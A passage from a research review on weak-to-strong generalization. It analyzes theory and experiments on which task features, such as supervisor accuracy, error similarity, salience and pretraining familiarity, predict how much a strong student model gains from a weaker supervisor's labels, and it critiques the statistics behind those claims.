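The alignment $\rho$ depends on the task as well as on pretraining, so the theory predicts that, other things being equal, weak supervision should work better when the answer relies on a concept that is prominent in the pretraining data. But calculating $\rho$ requires the target direction, which nobody knows for a real task, and a language model learns far more than one main concept. Yao and colleagues found that gains rose as models came to represent concepts more clearly as linear directions, and this measure of salience might replace $\rho$ in practice.

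The student in this model adjusts its own direction instead of training a last layer on fixed features, which is slightly closer to full fine-tuning. But the student learns only one direction, and the experiments with language models used linear probes.

### How weak labels can bring out a feature

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze a student whose features change during training. They set the problem in reward modeling and treat the correct reward as a sum of contributions from several tasks:

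$$r^*(x) = \sum_k r_k(\theta_k \cdot x).$$

Each task $k$ depends on one direction $\theta_k$. The student has learned from pretraining which small $s$-dimensional subspace contains $\theta_k$, but has not learned $\theta_k$ itself. The supervisor is a small network that has learned only the target task. It scores examples that lie mostly in the target subspace, and training uses a transformed version of these scores to adjust the student's first layer.

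Awano and Suzuki prove that the student can find the target direction with a number of examples roughly proportional to $s^{3/2}$, regardless of the dimension of the full input. The student also largely retains its features for the other tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct target labels, with inputs drawn from the whole space, needs many more examples and can overwrite features for related tasks.

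They checked this on artificial data with 1,024 input dimensions, subspaces of 128 dimensions and two related tasks. After 10,000 steps of weak supervision, the target units that started in a favorable position had an alignment of about 0.95 with the target direction. The units for the other task kept an alignment of about 1.0 with their own direction. After 20 million steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the target units had still not converged, while some units for the other task had an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction.

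The comparison overstates the benefit of weak labels, because the two methods also trained on different inputs. The reduction in examples comes largely from concentrating on the target subspace, and correct labels for the same inputs might have worked at least as well. More importantly, the theorem doesn't show that the student beats its supervisor on the target task, because the accuracy it guarantees for the target direction is limited by the supervisor's errors. Awano and Suzuki consider the student superior because it learns the target while keeping other abilities that the supervisor lacks. PGR on the target task would not measure this advantage.

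The theory suggests why some tasks might be easier to elicit than others. The student should need fewer examples when pretraining has narrowed the relevant feature to a small subspace, and it should learn the feature more accurately when more of the training inputs lie in that subspace. Awano and Suzuki use the second point to interpret a 2023 result in which generative fine-tuning raised PGR on reward modeling. They suggest that training on the conversations could have focused the model on relevant inputs. But they haven't measured the size of the subspace or the share of inputs in it for any real task.

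Their analysis covers changes to the representation only in a two-layer network, and it doesn't cover training the second layer, which turns the features into a reward. It also requires the target reward to depend on the size of the feature but not its sign, and to have no overall linear or quadratic trend. Yao and colleagues also exclude such trends. A reward that simply rises with helpfulness may be the most natural description of what a reward model has to learn, but it has a linear trend, so neither theory covers it.

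## Which features of a task go with larger gains

To predict the gain on a new task, researchers need a feature they can measure beforehand that correlates with gains across many tasks. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a strong correlation between gains and the similarity of the weak and strong models' errors over 15 language datasets. There is much less evidence for the other candidate features.

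| Feature | Measure | Evidence across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor accuracy | The supervisor's test score | The PGR formula can create a correlation by itself |
| Gap between supervisor and ceiling | Difference between their test scores | Rank correlation with the gain of 0.43 or −0.66 over six preference datasets, depending on the models |
| Salience | Accuracy with a few examples in the prompt, or with a linear probe | Averages over seven or more language tasks, but no correlation |
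| Pretraining exposure | Amount of similar material in the pretraining data | Individual cases such as chess and science questions |
| Similarity of errors | Agreement between the models beyond chance | Correlation of −0.85 over 15 language datasets, or −0.35 after an adjustment for accuracy |

Two further candidates, representation overlap and the overlap density that Shin and colleagues measured, have support mainly from comparisons within a task.

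### Supervisor accuracy and the gap to the ceiling

Supervisor accuracy is the easiest feature to measure. In the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues, PGR rose with the size of the supervisor on both language tasks and chess, but those comparisons kept the task fixed. Across tasks, the same pattern can appear without any real effect. Suppose the ceiling is 90% on every task and every student beats its supervisor by exactly 5 points:

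| Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Absolute gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 90% | 5 points | 0.17 |
| 70% | 75% | 90% | 5 points | 0.25 |
| 80% | 85% | 90% | 5 points | 0.50 |

PGR triples from the first row to the last, even though a better supervisor doesn't increase the gain. The absolute gain has the opposite problem. If every student recovered half of the gap, the gains in these three rows would be 15, 10 and 5 points, so better supervisors would seem harmful.

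Measurement error adds another false correlation, because the supervisor's score is in both the numerator and the denominator of PGR. For example, a student at 70%, a ceiling of 80% and a supervisor with a true accuracy of 60% give a PGR of 0.50. If the supervisor's measured accuracy is 2 points too high, PGR falls to 8/18, or 0.44. If it is 2 points too low, PGR rises to 12/22, or 0.55. This error makes PGR look lower on tasks where the supervisor seems better, while a constant gain makes it look higher. The two effects could cancel each other out or hide a real correlation.

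On chess, PGR was near zero for students of the smallest supervisors, where the gap was wide, and rose above 40% under better supervisors. Because PGR started near zero, dividing a constant gain by a shrinking gap can't fully explain the rise. This result comes from only one task, however.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by predicting the student's accuracy instead of PGR. They could first fit a formula that uses only the supervisor's and the ceiling's accuracies. Another task feature would then count as useful only if adding it improved predictions for tasks left out of the fit.

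The gap between supervisor and ceiling is no better established as a predictor. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* provides scores for six preference datasets in two model families, and the rank correlations given here were calculated from those scores for this report. Spearman's correlation between the size of the gap and the absolute gain is 0.43 for the Llama models and −0.66 for the Qwen3 models. Neither is significant at the 5% level, which with only six datasets requires a correlation of about 0.89 in either direction. The opposite signs are another reason not to expect a stable relationship.

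The gains agree better between the two families, with a rank correlation of 0.77, though this isn't significant either. If the datasets differ in something that affects the gains in both families, it doesn't seem to be the gap.

### Similarity of the two models' errors

Two models with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes. Goel and colleagues started from an existing measure called *error consistency*, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

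$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed share of such questions, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the models' accuracies. For models that are 80% and 75% accurate, the chance level is 65%. If they agree on 90% of yes-or-no questions, $\kappa$ is 0.25/0.35, or 0.71. If they agree on 70%, $\kappa$ is 0.14.

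Their own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), differs in that it uses the probability each model gives to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The second change makes no difference on yes-or-no tasks but would matter for chess moves. Calculating the observed agreement requires no correct labels, but the chance level depends on each model's average confidence in the correct answer, which a fairly small labeled sample could estimate.

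Goel and colleagues found that students gained more on tasks where the student and supervisor made less similar errors. They paired four supervisors of about 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the language datasets from 2023. They used code from EleutherAI and the confidence loss instead of naive fine-tuning. Before each student saw any weak labels, they measured its similarity to the trained supervisor on a validation set. This similarity had a correlation of −0.85 with the later gain.

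This correlation holds between tasks, which is a kind of evidence that most of the theories lack. Goel and colleagues fitted a separate line for each pair of models, so only the dataset varies along a line. They also report that similarity depends mostly on the dataset and varies little between model pairs on the same dataset.

But their gain is not the absolute gain over the supervisor. They measured it from the student's own starting accuracy, which they obtained by training a yes-or-no output layer for the pretrained model. On average, the accuracies were as follows:

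| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before weak supervision | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after weak supervision | 82.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% |

The average gain was 7.4 points, of which 4.1 only brought the student up to its supervisor's level. The remaining 3.3 points are the absolute gain over the supervisor. The PGR calculated from these averages is 46%.

Measuring gains from the student's starting accuracy could by itself produce much of the correlation. A student that starts out guessing on a yes-or-no task will agree with any supervisor about half the time, as expected by chance, so its similarity to the supervisor is about zero. It also has a lot of room to improve. On a task that the student already does well, the gain has to be small, and the remaining errors may fall on ambiguous or mislabeled questions that both models get wrong. Low similarity could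 therefore go with large gains because of starting accuracy, even if the supervisor's particular knowledge made no difference.

Goel and colleagues partly addressed this by controlling for the difference in accuracy between the supervisor and the starting student, which weakened the correlation to −0.35. Similarity then explains about 12% of the variation in gains that the accuracy difference leaves unexplained.

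The −0.35 should also apply to the absolute gain over the supervisor, because the two gains differ by exactly the supervisor's lead over the starting student, which the adjustment holds constant. This is modest evidence that similarity helps explain weak-to-strong gains in the usual sense. It doesn't carry over to PGR, which also depends on the ceiling.

The reported p-value for the adjusted correlation (p < 0.01) is probably too low. The 180 training runs used only 15 datasets, and runs on the same dataset are not independent, especially when similarity hardly varies within a dataset. If each dataset counted only once, an adjusted correlation of −0.35 would have a p-value of about 0.2. The unadjusted correlation of −0.85 would still be clearly significant.

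Goel and colleagues also tested some smaller supervisors but excluded them from the analysis because the gain was negative on some tasks, where the supervisor was less accurate than the starting student. They also dropped HellaSwag, on which the models often scored below 60%. Their correlation therefore describes fairly competent supervisors and can't hold for all supervisors. One that guessed at random would have zero similarity to every student, but the students would learn nothing from it.

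### Does the student learn what only the supervisor knows?

Goel and colleagues attribute the correlation to *complementary knowledge*, meaning that each model has knowledge the other lacks. To check this, they sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the strong ceiling answered them correctly. The shares below are calculated from their average accuracies, including the 89.2% of questions that at least one of the two models got right.

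| Which model is right | Share of questions | Student's accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ceiling | 10% | 72% |
| Only the supervisor | 3% | 42% |
| Neither | 11% | About 10% |

On the remaining 76% of questions, both models are right. The first row is evidence that weak labels bring out knowledge the student already had, since the supervisor's labels on those questions are wrong. The second row is evidence that students also learn from the supervisor, since even fine-tuning on correct labels did not lead the strong model to the right answer. Some of this could be luck, because about 10% of predictions changed when the researchers fine-tuned the same models on a different half of the data, but 42% is well above that.

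The two effects differ greatly in size. Multiplying each share by the student's accuracy gives about seven correct answers per 100 questions in the first row and about one in the second. This calculation is rough because it multiplies averages over different tasks, but it suggests that complementary knowledge of this strict kind adds little to the student's overall score.

The student also followed its supervisor more closely on the questions it trained on than on new ones. On the training questions, it was right on 59% of those that only the supervisor got right and 56% of those that only the ceiling got right. On new questions, these figures were 42% and 72%. Much of what the student copied from the weak labels, right or wrong, therefore did not carry over to new questions.

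These results don't show that dissimilar errors cause larger gains. Goel and colleagues point out that testing this would require making one model less similar to another without harming its abilities, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Their experiments also don't cover chess or reward modeling. CAPA could in principle be applied to both, but getting its full advantages on chess would require each model's probabilities for all possible moves.

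### How salient the task is to the student

A task is *salient* to the student model if it is easy to elicit the model's existing knowledge of the task. Burns and colleagues studied salience with few-shot prompts and with linear probes.

A few-shot prompt contains a handful of labeled examples and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The researchers tested five-example prompts on seven language datasets covering science, reading, social situations and ethics. As with zero-shot prompts, only the largest models had good accuracy. When the labels were correct, these models did about as well as fine-tuned models on many of the tasks.

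When the prompts contained weak labels, accuracy was lower than with correct labels, but it improved with better supervisors, as it did in fine-tuning. For the largest students, prompting with five weak labels worked about as well as naive fine-tuning on the whole weakly labeled dataset, or better. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally worked better than either.

Five labels contain very little information about a supervisor's pattern of errors, so the student is unlikely to have learned that pattern from them, but they can indicate what the task is and what form the answer should take. The few-shot results therefore support the idea that large models already have the ability to do many of these tasks. However, the published averages compare model sizes rather than tasks, so they don't show that more salient tasks have higher PGRs.

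The probe results are also averages over a group of language tasks. With correct labels, linear probes reached 72% accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 82%, so the pretrained model's final representation doesn't encode the answers fully linearly. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on weak labels first, the probe reached 78%. Weak supervision made the task more salient, so a measurement on the pretrained model may miss part of what determines the gain. Burns and colleagues compare this with earlier work on misleading cues, where models trained on biased labels gave biased answers but still represented the intended concept well.

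EleutherAI explains salience in terms of the student's prior. The weak labels fit the supervisor's rules of thumb better than they fit the truth, but pretraining may give the student a prior that favors the truth. In this account, the salience of the correct answer matters only relative to that of the supervisor's mistakes. Two tasks could be equally easy for the student and still have different gains if the supervisor's errors are easier to recognize and copy on one than on the other.

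EleutherAI also tried to make the student rely more on what was already salient to it. In one experiment, the trained student relabeled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model learned from the new labels. The researchers repeated this once more but found no consistent improvement. Training the student on a probe's predictions, or dropping the 10% of examples where a probe's predictions differed most from the weak labels, generally did worse than ordinary training. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly all of the model's knowledge of these tasks. Another possibility is that the truth is not always what is most salient to the student.

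A proper test would measure salience separately for each task and compare it with the gain. If researchers defined salience as few-shot accuracy divided by the ceiling's accuracy, a ceiling score that was too high by chance would lower both salience and PGR, and the two would seem to be related. They could avoid this by calculating salience from one ceiling run and PGR from another. They would also have to separate salience from starting ability, which can raise PGR by itself.

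### Whether the task was familiar from pretraining

A task might be salient to a model because the pretraining data included something similar. Burns and colleagues conjecture that such familiar tasks are easier to elicit. They expect familiarity to help prompting more than fine-tuning, which would make the few-shot results above look especially good. They had not yet tested either conjecture.

The chess results offer some support. The pretraining data included many chess games, and PGR exceeded 40% when the supervisor was good enough and close to the student in size. The models evidently had knowledge of chess that training on imperfect labels could bring out.

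PGR was close to zero for other pairs of models with the same pretraining dataset, which counts against the conjecture. For a given supervisor, PGR was lowest for the largest students, which had presumably learned the most from the games. Familiarity with the games therefore can't determine the gain by itself.

It is also unclear how familiar the chess task was, because a model could become very good at predicting ordinary play without learning to look for an unusual winning move. Familiarity could even make a supervisor's mistakes easier to copy. Burns and colleagues worry that this could happen with future models, which will have learned from human writing how people think and where they go wrong. Something similar might happen in chess if the supervisor's errors resemble moves in the pretraining games, but nobody has shown that it does.

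The most direct evidence comes from changing the model's exposure to related material. Generative fine-tuning, in which students are trained on the preference conversations without the preferences, raised PGR on reward modeling. Yao and colleagues found that students began to outperform their supervisors only after enough pretraining. Both results suggest that exposure can help, but each compares models on the same task. To compare tasks, someone would have to measure how much related material the pretraining data contain for each dataset and check whether that amount predicts the gain. This is possible for models with public pretraining data, such as Pythia and OLMo, but outsiders can't do it for GPT-4.

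EleutherAI's collection includes two versions of SciQ that would be useful for testing how much familiarity matters. Both have the same questions, but only one includes a passage that supports the answer. Without the passage, the model has to rely more on what it remembers. If familiarity mattered a great deal, changing the amount of related pretraining should affect results more on the version without the passage.

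### Too few tasks and hidden names

The original three-way contrast can't separate these explanations. Language tasks, chess and reward modeling differ in supervisor accuracy, gap, salience, exposure and probably error similarity. Three tasks can be ranked in only six ways, so a feature unrelated to the gains has a one-in-six chance of matching their order. With five independent features of this kind, the chance that at least one matches is 60%. If the exact reverse order also counts as a match, the chance rises to 87%.

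The 22 language datasets provide less evidence than 22 independent tests would, because four come from the ETHICS collection and at least five ask questions about a passage of text. Even with independent tasks, researchers would need about 62 to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.35 at the usual 5% significance level, and more to compare several features at once.

Outsiders also can't use the original language results to test most of these features, because Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names in their charts with randomly ordered numbers for confidentiality. Readers can see how much the student gained on dataset 7, for example, but can't tell whether it is SciQ, which the researchers give as an example of likely exposure. They can't match the gains to text length, overlap density or the amount of related pretraining material either.

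Each dataset keeps the same number from chart to chart, and some appear in both the main results and the linear probe experiment. Readers could therefore estimate the values from the two charts and check whether datasets with better probes also have larger gains. They could also compare datasets 5 to 12, on which the researchers tuned their methods, with the rest. These estimates would be imprecise, and a table of the three accuracies for each named dataset would be far more useful. EleutherAI and Goel and colleagues name their datasets but present the individual gains in charts, so an exact rank correlation would still require the underlying scores.
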